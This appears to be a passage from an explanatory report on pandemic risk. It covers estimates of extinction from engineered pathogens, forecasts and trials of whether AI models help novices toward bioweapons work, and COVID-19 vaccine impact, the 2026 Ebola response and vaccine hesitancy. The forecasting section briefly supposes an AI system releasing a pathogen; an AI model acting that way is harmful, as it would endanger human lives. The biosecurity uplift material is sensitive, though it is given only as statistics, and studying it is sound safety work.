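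Thorstad accepts most of these facts but does not think they support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Gryphon's thousand-page report never mentioned existential risk. Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that the Soviet programme, in twenty years, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a civilisation-ending pathogen as a deterrent, but Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim, unlike a pathogen. He also disputes the common claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, the example would show only that some people have such motives, and Ord needs to show that they will soon be able to act on them.

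Extinction is also very hard to cause. If it means fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease and its consequences would have to kill all but one in every 1.7 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. But they argue that some diseases are already extremely lethal, others already spread almost universally, and biotechnology might one day combine such traits. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

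Several of Thorstad's sources describe past biology, and a reader of his essay objected that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century. Amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085. Another reader thought the risk would probably rise but still found Ord's figure ad hoc, since vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. That reader suggested replacing at least part of the guess with data, by measuring how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as sequencing became cheaper and projecting the trend forward.

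Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer a more general reason not to be reassured by tiny estimates. When a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, they argue, uncertainty usually raises its probability, because it reduces confidence that the risk really is so small. Suppose a model gives a yearly risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

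0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000. If the true risk in the bad case were 1 in 100,000, the overall figure would rise by only 9 per cent. Someone who uses this argument to defend a high estimate therefore still has to say how bad the bad case is, and why.

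### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Thorstad also maintains that most experts are deeply sceptical of figures like Ord's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence, because its organisers asked people who work on biological risk for their own estimates. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams whose members tried to persuade each other. The separate surveys on catastrophe and extinction took place before and after the tournament.

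Williams reports the median answers, where a catastrophe means the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
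| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of less than four for an engineered catastrophe and by a factor of a hundred for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, crudely, that the experts expected about one engineered catastrophe in three to end in extinction, and the superforecasters one in 80. So they mostly disagreed about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe. The experts' ratio is much higher than the one in ten that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed even for attacks that had already killed 5 billion people.

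Only 14 of the participants counted as biorisk experts, of whom eight were graduate students and one was a professor. The figures for catastrophe and extinction come from the final survey, which seven of the 14 completed, so the expert median is the fourth-highest answer. The organisers had also recruited partly among people who study existential risk, who are more likely to think that risk high. The experts' 1 per cent estimate shows that some people with relevant training take the danger seriously, but it cannot establish what biosecurity experts in general believe.

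The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 2. But their median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts gave a higher chance of extinction than the superforecasters did, even though they expected fewer of the attacks that might lead to it. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two sets of questions, or may have had other routes to extinction in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

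In their written arguments, which covered the less extreme questions, most teams expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people. Many also doubted that anyone would want a biological weapon, because it cannot be aimed and because guns, poisons and nuclear weapons already exist. Some replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone would not need to aim it.

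The superforecasters' record on short-range questions may not carry over to a question about 2100. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate on them. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to their views on existential risk. These results give no reason to prefer either 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent.

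The table below puts the estimates for the worst outcomes together.

| Estimate | Outcome and period | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by about 2120 | 1 in 30 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 100 |
| Power law, terrorism | Extinction within a century | 1 in 7,000 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 10,000 |
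| Power law, war | Extinction within a century | 1 in 20,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625,000 |

The three highest figures are all judgements by people with a particular interest in catastrophic risk. The superforecasters' estimates are close to those calculated from historical data, but this is weak confirmation, because forecasters in the tournament also tended to start from historical rates. If technology makes pandemics more likely than they were in the past, both sets of estimates will be too low.

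### Forecasts of AI's effect

Researchers have tested this possibility most directly for artificial intelligence. The concern is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could give unskilled people expert help. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence did not support the popular fears. A few months later, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities.

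Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance of one occurring in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could score as well as a top team of virologists on the same test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, it had already done so.

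The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

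The experts' estimate of 1.5 per cent a year was for a hypothetical case in which AI passed the test. Now that AI has passed it, they might not put the risk that high, because they could instead decide that the test was easier than they had thought. In a later survey by the same institute, conducted after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. This tentatively suggests that experts would decide the test was easier, though the two surveys had different respondents.

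Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers with a model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. He multiplies estimates for a series of steps, from the number of people with the ability and intent to the number of deaths. He estimates that without help from AI, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI became a capable coach in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the chance would be 1 per cent a year, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent respectively. The agreement with the expert survey is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because Righetti worked on both and used forecasting data in his model.

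These epidemics would be far smaller than a global catastrophe. In Righetti's model, an epidemic would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, and the upper figure is about 0.1 per cent of humanity. With AI coaching, he estimates an average of 14,000 deaths a year, compared with the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues expect from natural respiratory pandemics. His estimate excludes accidents and attacks by states or larger organisations. It covers known kinds of virus, and rises to 50,000 deaths a year if AI helps attackers find new ones.

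### A laboratory trial with novices

Forecasts like these depend on whether help from a chatbot makes people better at laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

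Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps, but none of the differences in success on individual tasks was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. People who used AI more did not do better on the one task for which the researchers could test this.

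The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also does not show how many novices could make a virus on their own, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the steps together.

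AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training can perform at or above expert level with AI. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle in the laboratory. People who already have that skill might gain more from AI, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, trials with experts are harder to design, and nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

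Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the novice trial's result. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Forecasters, who had been slow to foresee AI's success on written tests, had therefore expected its success in the laboratory too soon. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

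AI models have improved greatly since the trial, but there is little public evidence on how much the newer ones help in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning exercise in which novices scored lower with the company's model than with a rival one. The exercise involved no laboratory work and had no comparison group without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

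Parry and colleagues also asked how a stronger result would change the forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. The forecasters evidently think that lack of skill is only one obstacle to causing an epidemic, since they expect a fivefold gain in skill to roughly double the risk.

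## How many lives pandemic vaccines save, and why speed decides it

A vaccine can save the lives of the people who receive it, and if it makes them less likely to catch and pass on the infection, it also protects the people around them. The COVID-19 vaccines did both at first, but over time they did far more to prevent deaths than to slow the spread of the virus.

To block an infection altogether, the body needs plenty of antibodies already in the nose and throat, and antibody levels fall within months of a dose. New variants also escape many of the antibodies that remain. Severe illness takes longer to develop, which gives the immune system's memory cells time to respond, and some of those cells recognise parts of the virus that hardly differ between variants. A vaccinated person in 2022 could therefore easily catch COVID-19, but was much less likely to die of it than someone with no immunity.

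Epidemiologists at Imperial College London attributed 79 per cent of the lives saved in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination to direct protection and the rest to reduced spread (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, 2022). That year ended in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was starting to displace Delta. Omicron infects vaccinated people more readily than Delta did, so reduced spread probably accounted for a smaller share of the benefit afterwards.

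### Two estimates of the lives saved

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines saved up to 19.8 million lives in their first year, from 8 December 2020, when the first person outside a trial received a dose, to 8 December 2021. They simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, leaving out China. People in the simulation catch the virus, then recover or die at rates that depend on their age, and those who recover gradually lose their immunity. The researchers adjusted how readily the virus spread over time until the simulated deaths matched the real ones. They then ran each epidemic again with the same rates of spread but no vaccines, and counted the extra deaths as lives that vaccines had saved.

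The result depends on which death toll the simulation is fitted to. When it is fitted to the COVID-19 deaths that countries reported, the estimate is 14.4 million lives saved. The estimate rises to 19.8 million, with a 95 per cent range of 19.1 to 20.4 million, when the simulation is fitted to excess deaths, which include unrecorded ones. In that version, 31.4 million people would have died during the year if there had been no vaccines, so vaccination prevented 63 per cent of the deaths.

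Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, arrived at only 2.5 million for a much longer period, from the first doses to October 2024. Their figure ranged from 1.4 to 4.0 million as they varied their assumptions. Instead of simulating an epidemic, they sorted people by age, by whether they lived in long-term care, by whether the benefit came before or after Omicron appeared, and by whether they had already had COVID-19 when they got vaccinated. In its simplest form, a calculation of this kind multiplies four numbers for each group:

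lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would catch the virus × infection fatality rate × share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents

This formula leaves out the benefit of reduced spread, but that explains little of the gap, because direct protection alone accounts for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million lives that Watson and colleagues estimate vaccines saved.

The two totals differ by a factor of eight, and the gap widens when they cover the same period. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that 57 per cent of the lives saved were in the Omicron period, which leaves about 1.1 million for the earlier period, or one eighteenth of Watson and colleagues' figure. The difference per dose is just as large, with one death averted for every 5,400 doses in Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate and one for every 280 in Watson and colleagues'. Some difference per dose is expected, because many later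 doses were boosters or went to people who had already had the virus.

### What drives the gap

The infection fatality rate matters most directly, because halving it in the formula halves the lives saved. Watson and colleagues' figures imply a high rate. Adding the deaths that happened to those that vaccines prevented gives about 38 million deaths by December 2021 without vaccines, or 0.6 per cent of the population of the modelled countries. If we ignore deaths from repeat infections, the fatality rate must have been 0.6 per cent if everyone caught the virus, and higher if some people did not.

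That figure depends on a high estimate of excess deaths. For countries without good records, Watson and colleagues used estimates from The Economist's model, which bring total excess deaths to 18.0 million without China. WHO's estimate for the whole world over almost the same period is 14.9 million. In Iraq and Sudan, the simulation could not reproduce the estimated deaths in recent waves because there was no one left in it to infect. Either the estimates of excess deaths there were too high, some of the deaths had causes other than COVID-19, or the virus killed a larger share of those infected than the simulation assumed.

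Earlier infections also reduce a vaccine's benefit, because people who have recovered already have some protection. In Ioannidis and colleagues' main analysis, 82 per cent of the people saved had been vaccinated before they ever caught the virus. Watson and colleagues' simulation also includes immunity from infection, but that immunity fades and the Delta variant partly evades it. When the simulated Delta wave was large, assuming more evasion raised the estimated number of lives saved, because more people could catch the virus again.

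Watson and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that the rates of spread in 2021 would have been the same without vaccines. People were meeting more freely that year partly because they could get vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept or reimposed restrictions, and many people would have stayed at home as deaths rose. The 19.8 million is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many more people would have died. Vaccines also made those restrictions unnecessary, but that is a different benefit. The narrow range of 19.1 to 20.4 million covers only uncertainty about the rates of spread and how well the vaccines worked, not uncertainty about how people would have behaved without them.

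Two other estimates suggest that Ioannidis and colleagues' main analysis is too low for the period before Omicron, when it puts the deaths averted worldwide at 1.1 million. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccination averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of deaths from all causes in 141 countries. Some of Ioannidis and colleagues' alternative analyses do put most of the benefit before Omicron. Neither of the two other studies shows that 19.8 million is wrong, because one covers few countries and the other stops in the middle of the rollout.

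The dispute is about how many millions of lives the vaccines saved, and even the lowest figure, 1.4 million, is a large benefit. Stefania Boccia, senior researcher on the lower estimate published in July 2025, said in a news release that the benefit was important overall, HealthDay reported. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the people saved were aged 60 and over, and 0.01 per cent were children and adolescents. That pattern is specific to COVID-19. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and a vaccine against a similar disease would have to reach far more people to prevent the same share of deaths.

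### Why a few months matter so much

A vaccine helps most before people catch the virus, and an epidemic that grows exponentially leaves little time to vaccinate them. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which would turn a thousand infections into about a billion. Growth would slow before then as the virus ran out of people to infect, so a vaccine that took 100 days to develop would arrive near the peak.

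The table shows how much an outbreak grows in 100 days and in 326 days, the time from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020 to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine that December.

| Infections double every | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 million times | More than the world population |
| 20 days | 32 times | 81,000 times |
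| 50 days | 4 times | 92 times |
| 100 days | 2 times | 10 times |

At the fastest rate of spread, even the faster vaccine comes too late for most people. If isolation, masks and closures stretch the doubling time to 50 days, an outbreak of 1,000 infections grows to 4,000 by the time the faster vaccine is ready, and to 92,000 by the time the slower one is. A fast vaccine therefore helps most where other measures have slowed the spread, and those measures are easier to sustain if people know they will need them for months rather than years.

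The experience of 2021 is consistent with this. Watson and colleagues found that vaccines saved especially many lives in WHO's European region, partly because countries there had vaccinated more people before Delta arrived. They attributed few saved lives to vaccines in countries such as New Zealand, which kept the virus out until most people had protection, because they assumed that these countries would have continued to keep it out. Yet slowing the spread gave vaccines the most time to work in these countries.

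### Unequal supply in 2021

Much of the world was still waiting for COVID-19 vaccines long after regulators had authorised them. By December 2021, according to Watson and colleagues, 69 per cent of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4 per cent in low-income countries. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in poorer countries by the end of the year, and WHO wanted 40 per cent in every country. Rich countries had bought up much of the supply, manufacturers did not deliver what they had promised COVAX, and some doses arrived unpredictably and close to expiry.

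Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines would have saved 157,000 more lives if every country had reached COVAX's target, or 599,000 more if every country had reached WHO's. In low-income countries, reaching WHO's target would have more than doubled the lives saved, from 180,000 to 380,000. These figures come from the same simulation as the 19.8 million, so they share its weaknesses. The study that CIDRAP describes suggests a larger relative loss, since equitable distribution among the 141 countries would have saved 3.03 million lives in the first eight months instead of 2.4 million.

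Ioannidis and colleagues' results suggest that redistributing doses would have led to few extra deaths in rich countries if the doses had come from young people, since people under 30 account for less than 0.1 per cent of the lives saved in the analysis. An older person in a poor country who had not yet had the virus would have benefited far more from the same dose.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission aims to make safe, effective and accessible vaccines, drugs and tests available within 100 days of a pandemic threat appearing. One of its main backers is CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) explains what meeting that goal would require for vaccines.

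Vaccine development begins when researchers sequence the pathogen's genome and choose which part of the pathogen to show to the immune system. This step is already fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours. A manufacturer then makes a small batch for animal tests and for a phase 1 trial, which checks safety and the immune response in a few dozen volunteers.

Larger trials then test whether the vaccine prevents disease. These are harder to speed up, because researchers must wait until enough people have fallen ill to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants. Measures that slow an outbreak allow more time to prepare a vaccine but can also lengthen its trial. Regulators then review the results, and factories produce and ship doses. To save time, manufacturers can start production "at risk", before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

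Vaccine platforms shorten several of these stages. A platform is a standard delivery vehicle, such as a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA) or a harmless adenovirus, into which developers insert genetic instructions from the new pathogen. Manufacturing stays much the same, and regulators can use safety data from earlier vaccines of the same type. When Moderna adapted its COVID-19 vaccine to Omicron, approval took nine weeks.

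Prototype vaccines save time at the design stage. Researchers develop and test a vaccine against one member of a viral family in advance, so they know which protein to target and how to measure immunity when a related virus causes an outbreak. CEPI favours this approach because nobody knows which virus will come next. The approach helps much less against a virus from a family that researchers have neglected.

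Watson and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what the mission might have achieved in COVID-19. They imply about 6.4 million excess deaths before vaccination began and 11.6 million in the year after. Gopal and colleagues calculated that it took 586 days to develop the vaccines and deliver them to a billion people, which is more than the number of people aged 65 and over in the world. If the vaccines had been authorised after 100 days instead of 326 and rolled out at the same pace, the billionth person would have received a dose 226 days earlier, around the end of 2020. Nearly two thirds of the 18 million deaths came after that point, so a vaccine in 100 days could plausibly have saved several million more lives, provided that older people in poor countries received it too. The final trials would have to fit into the 100 days, which has not yet happened for any new vaccine.

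### The hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks of 2026

Two outbreaks in 2026 tested how fast researchers could respond to viruses that had no approved vaccine or drug. The smaller one began on the cruise ship M/V *Hondius*, where passengers fell ill with Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. *Hantavirus Disease in a Changing World* (Adhikari, 2026) reports 13 cases and three deaths. Health authorities followed up contacts in several countries, and the outbreak ended before any vaccine could have helped.

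Scientists had known about hantaviruses for decades, but *Tools to fight hantavirus show promise despite limited funding* (Batschke and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that governments and companies had not invested enough to take a vaccine or drug through the necessary trials, because infections are rare. Promising candidates exist. In June, Gavi's *Could a hantavirus vaccine be on the horizon?* reported that one dose of an experimental mRNA vaccine completely protected animals against Andes virus.

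The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has been far more deadly. A vaccine already existed for Zaire ebolavirus, but the cause of this outbreak is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative. By 2 December it had killed 6,209 of the 12,550 people with confirmed infections, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO had declared an international emergency on 17 May, and the partners in the 100 Days Mission counted the 100 days from that date.

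Vaccine platforms made the early stages much faster. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), from the secretariat that tracks the mission, reports that the Serum Institute of India made trial doses of Oxford University's adenovirus vaccine within two weeks. The first volunteer received one on 24 July, day 68. Moderna's mRNA vaccine followed on day 79. CEPI counts from the first report to WHO, and by that measure the adenovirus platform reached its first volunteer in half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

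On day 100, however, both vaccines were still in phase 1. WHO's advisers recommended them for a trial in the DRC only in early November, and allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026) puts the expected results in early 2027, more than 225 days after the emergency began. At the end of November, Euronews' *Uganda begins Africa's first mRNA Ebola vaccine trial* (2026) reported that researchers were testing Moderna's vaccine on 224 volunteers in Uganda. According to CEPI, developers started with no substantial data on Bundibugyo virus from the fast platforms, no quick way to measure immunity to it, and no agreements for moving samples across borders.

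Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, was available from the first day, but its use was delayed mainly because nobody knew whether it also protected against Bundibugyo virus. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) recounts that WHO's advisers did not give it priority in May but changed their minds on 31 July, when new data pointed to possible cross-protection. The DRC then received doses for a trial and for health workers, of whom 160 had caught Ebola and 43 had died by day 100, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola at 100 days*. On 27 October, day 163, ABC News reported the first inoculation in an Ebola vaccine trial (*1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine*, 2026). Studying cross-protection before the outbreak might have saved many of those weeks.

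Drug trials started sooner because researchers had written the plans in advance. They had agreed the protocol for the main trial, PARTNERS, at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024, and needed only to add sections for the new virus and countries. The first patient joined on day 46. The trial randomly assigns each patient to receive an antibody, the antiviral remdesivir, both or neither in addition to ordinary care, so it can test the drugs separately and together. IPPS calls it the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments ever, but in early November its first findings were still months away. Drugs also lack the dedicated funding that CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi provide for vaccines, so it is less clear who would pay to produce and supply one that worked.

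A vaccine that arrives late could still save many lives in this outbreak, because the spread has slowed. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from WHO's count of 515 on 6 June to 5,794 on 26 August, doubling about every 23 days. Over the next 98 days they little more than doubled, with new cases steady at roughly 65 to 70 a day and about 35 deaths a day. (Confirmed cases also depend on how much testing the DRC can do, so the true trend may differ.)

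Uganda stopped its part of the outbreak without a vaccine. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that local transmission there ended after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. In the DRC, violence, displacement and fear have made it harder for health workers to find and monitor people who might carry the virus. They have followed up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts in recent weeks, short of their 95 per cent target. The vaccine trial also depends on this tracing, because ring vaccination offers doses to the contacts of each confirmed case. CEPI's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* judged in August that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective rollout, even if a vaccine had been ready.

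## What vaccine hesitancy is and how common it is

The effect of a vaccine depends on uptake, the share of eligible people who get vaccinated. Some people go without because they don't want the vaccine. Others can't get to a clinic, or mean to go and never do. Vaccine hesitancy is usually defined as delaying or refusing vaccination when it is available, a definition that comes from a 2014 report by an expert group advising WHO. Researchers still use versions of it, as in *Recent enough to matter* (2026), a study of people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A parent who puts off a child's measles vaccination for a year is hesitant in this sense, but a parent whose clinic has run out of doses isn't.

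The group named three factors that affect hesitancy. Confidence is trust in the vaccine, in the health workers who give it and in the officials who recommend it. Complacency is the belief that the disease poses little danger. Convenience covers distance, cost and waiting times. It fits the definition of hesitancy awkwardly, because a vaccine is hardly available to someone who can't reach or afford it.

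In 2018 the psychologist Cornelia Betsch and her colleagues turned these ideas into a questionnaire, the 5C scale, which measures five factors. It keeps confidence and complacency, and replaces convenience with constraints. It adds calculation, which is how much people search for information and weigh the risks, and collective responsibility, which is their willingness to get vaccinated to protect others.

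| Factor | A typical reason for not getting vaccinated | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Fear of side effects | Safety data from someone the person trusts |
| Complacency | The disease seems mild | Information about the person's own risk |
| Constraints | No appointments outside working hours | Evening clinics or vaccination at work |
| Calculation | The person is still comparing the risks | Clear figures for both the vaccine and the disease |
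| Collective responsibility | Enough other people seem to be immune | An explanation of how vaccination protects others |

People go unvaccinated for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The University of Michigan's *Why aren't more older adults getting flu or COVID-19 shots?* reports a winter 2025–26 poll of 2,964 Americans aged 50 and over. Among those without a recent flu vaccine, 28 per cent said they didn't think they needed it, 19 per cent worried about side effects and 10 per cent hadn't thought of it. A text message might be enough for people who hadn't thought of it, but it would not reassure those worried about side effects.

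Some reasons for declining a vaccine don't clearly belong to one factor. *Acceptability of a proposed new tuberculosis vaccine among people deprived of liberty*, a study of Brazilian prisoners, used the five factors to sort possible obstacles to a future vaccine. It counted people as distrusting the vaccine's safety if they gave pregnancy or breastfeeding as a reason to decline it. A pregnant woman who wants to ask her doctor first therefore gets the same label as someone who distrusts all vaccines, although she is probably much easier to reassure.

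### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of how many people are hesitant range from a few per cent to about half, largely because researchers measure different things. *Prevalence of vaccine hesitancy in Italy* reports that 46 per cent of 52,094 adults were hesitant in 2024 and 2025. The study used an attitude scale, which adds up people's answers to statements about vaccines, and counted anyone above a certain score as hesitant, even if they accepted every vaccine they were offered.

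People with doubts don't necessarily call themselves hesitant. In *Gender Dynamics in Vaccine Acceptance and Hesitancy Among Primary Caregivers in Ethiopia*, an index built from several answers classed 51 per cent of 980 caregivers as hesitant, but 78 per cent denied any hesitancy when asked directly. Many thought the word meant only outright refusal. Some may also have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

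Questions about a particular vaccine usually find less hesitancy than attitude scales do. *Predictors of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the UK household longitudinal study* found that 18 per cent of adults were unwilling to take a COVID-19 vaccine if offered one. People who answer such questions are only predicting what they will do, before they know how well the vaccine will work or how bad the epidemic will get.

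Vaccination records usually don't show why someone is unvaccinated. The person may have refused, forgotten or never received an invitation. Some records do include refusals. Curtis, Inglesby and colleagues (2022), in *Recording of ‘COVID-19 vaccine declined’*, studied such entries across the records of 57.9 million patients in England. These entries only cover people who had the chance to say no to a health worker.

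### What 1.1 million people in England did next

In January 2026 *The Lancet* published a study by researchers at Imperial College London that linked people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination with whether they were later vaccinated. The study used REACT, a programme that had monitored COVID-19 in random samples of the English population. O'Hare reports in *Insights into COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy could help future vaccine rollouts* that 1.1 million adults took part between January 2021 and March 2022. They said whether they had been vaccinated or intended to be, and those who were reluctant chose their reasons from a list of 23 or wrote their own. The researchers then checked participants' National Health Service vaccination records up to May 2024.

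*Most Vaccine Hesitancy can be Successfully Overcome, New Lancet Study Finds* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a study that classed people as hesitant if they had refused the vaccine, planned to refuse it or had not decided. Over the whole study period, 37,982 people, or 3.3 per cent, met this definition. The share fell from 8 per cent in January 2021 to 1.1 per cent a year later, then rose to 2.2 per cent during the Omicron wave. Most adults had not yet been offered the vaccine in early 2021, so the 8 per cent includes many people for whom the decision was still hypothetical.

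*Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) reports that 15,744 of the 24,229 hesitant people whose records the researchers could link, or 65 per cent, later had at least one dose. This excludes the other 13,753 hesitant people, and hesitant participants were less likely than others to let the researchers see their records. The share among all hesitant participants would be 41 per cent if none of those excluded got vaccinated and 78 per cent if all of them did. The true figure is probably somewhat below 65 per cent, because people who distrust the authorities may be less willing both to share their records and to accept a vaccine.

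Most of the common reasons for hesitancy came from the vaccine being new. Among those who gave a reason, 41 per cent worried about long-term health effects, 39 per cent wanted to wait and see whether it worked, and 37 per cent worried about side effects. People with concerns about effectiveness or health were the most likely to get vaccinated later. *A systematic review of the determinants of vaccine hesitancy in the UK* also found that newness was the most common concern about vaccines themselves, and that many people delayed until they had more information. Any vaccine against a new pandemic will raise the same concern. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable, but if infections double every five days, the epidemic will be 64 times as large after a month.

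Other reasons were more persistent. McDonald reports in *How did attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines change over time?* that people who mentioned a lack of trust, a low personal risk or a general opposition to vaccines were two to three times less likely to get vaccinated than people who did not. Studies of this kind often compare odds rather than probabilities, which makes differences look larger when the outcome is common. If this comparison is of odds, and 70 per cent of the people without these reasons got vaccinated, then between 44 and 54 per cent of the people with them did too, so even a lack of trust would often not have stopped people from getting vaccinated.

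Hesitant people were more likely to stay unvaccinated if they were older, had less education, lived in deprived areas or had already had COVID-19. Older people were less often hesitant, but Joi suggests that their reasons, such as an earlier bad reaction or an illness, may have been more lasting. Among hesitant people aged 74 and over, 12 per cent opposed vaccines in general, compared with 2.5 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Even a few older people refusing can matter a great deal, because most of the lives COVID-19 vaccines saved were those of older people.

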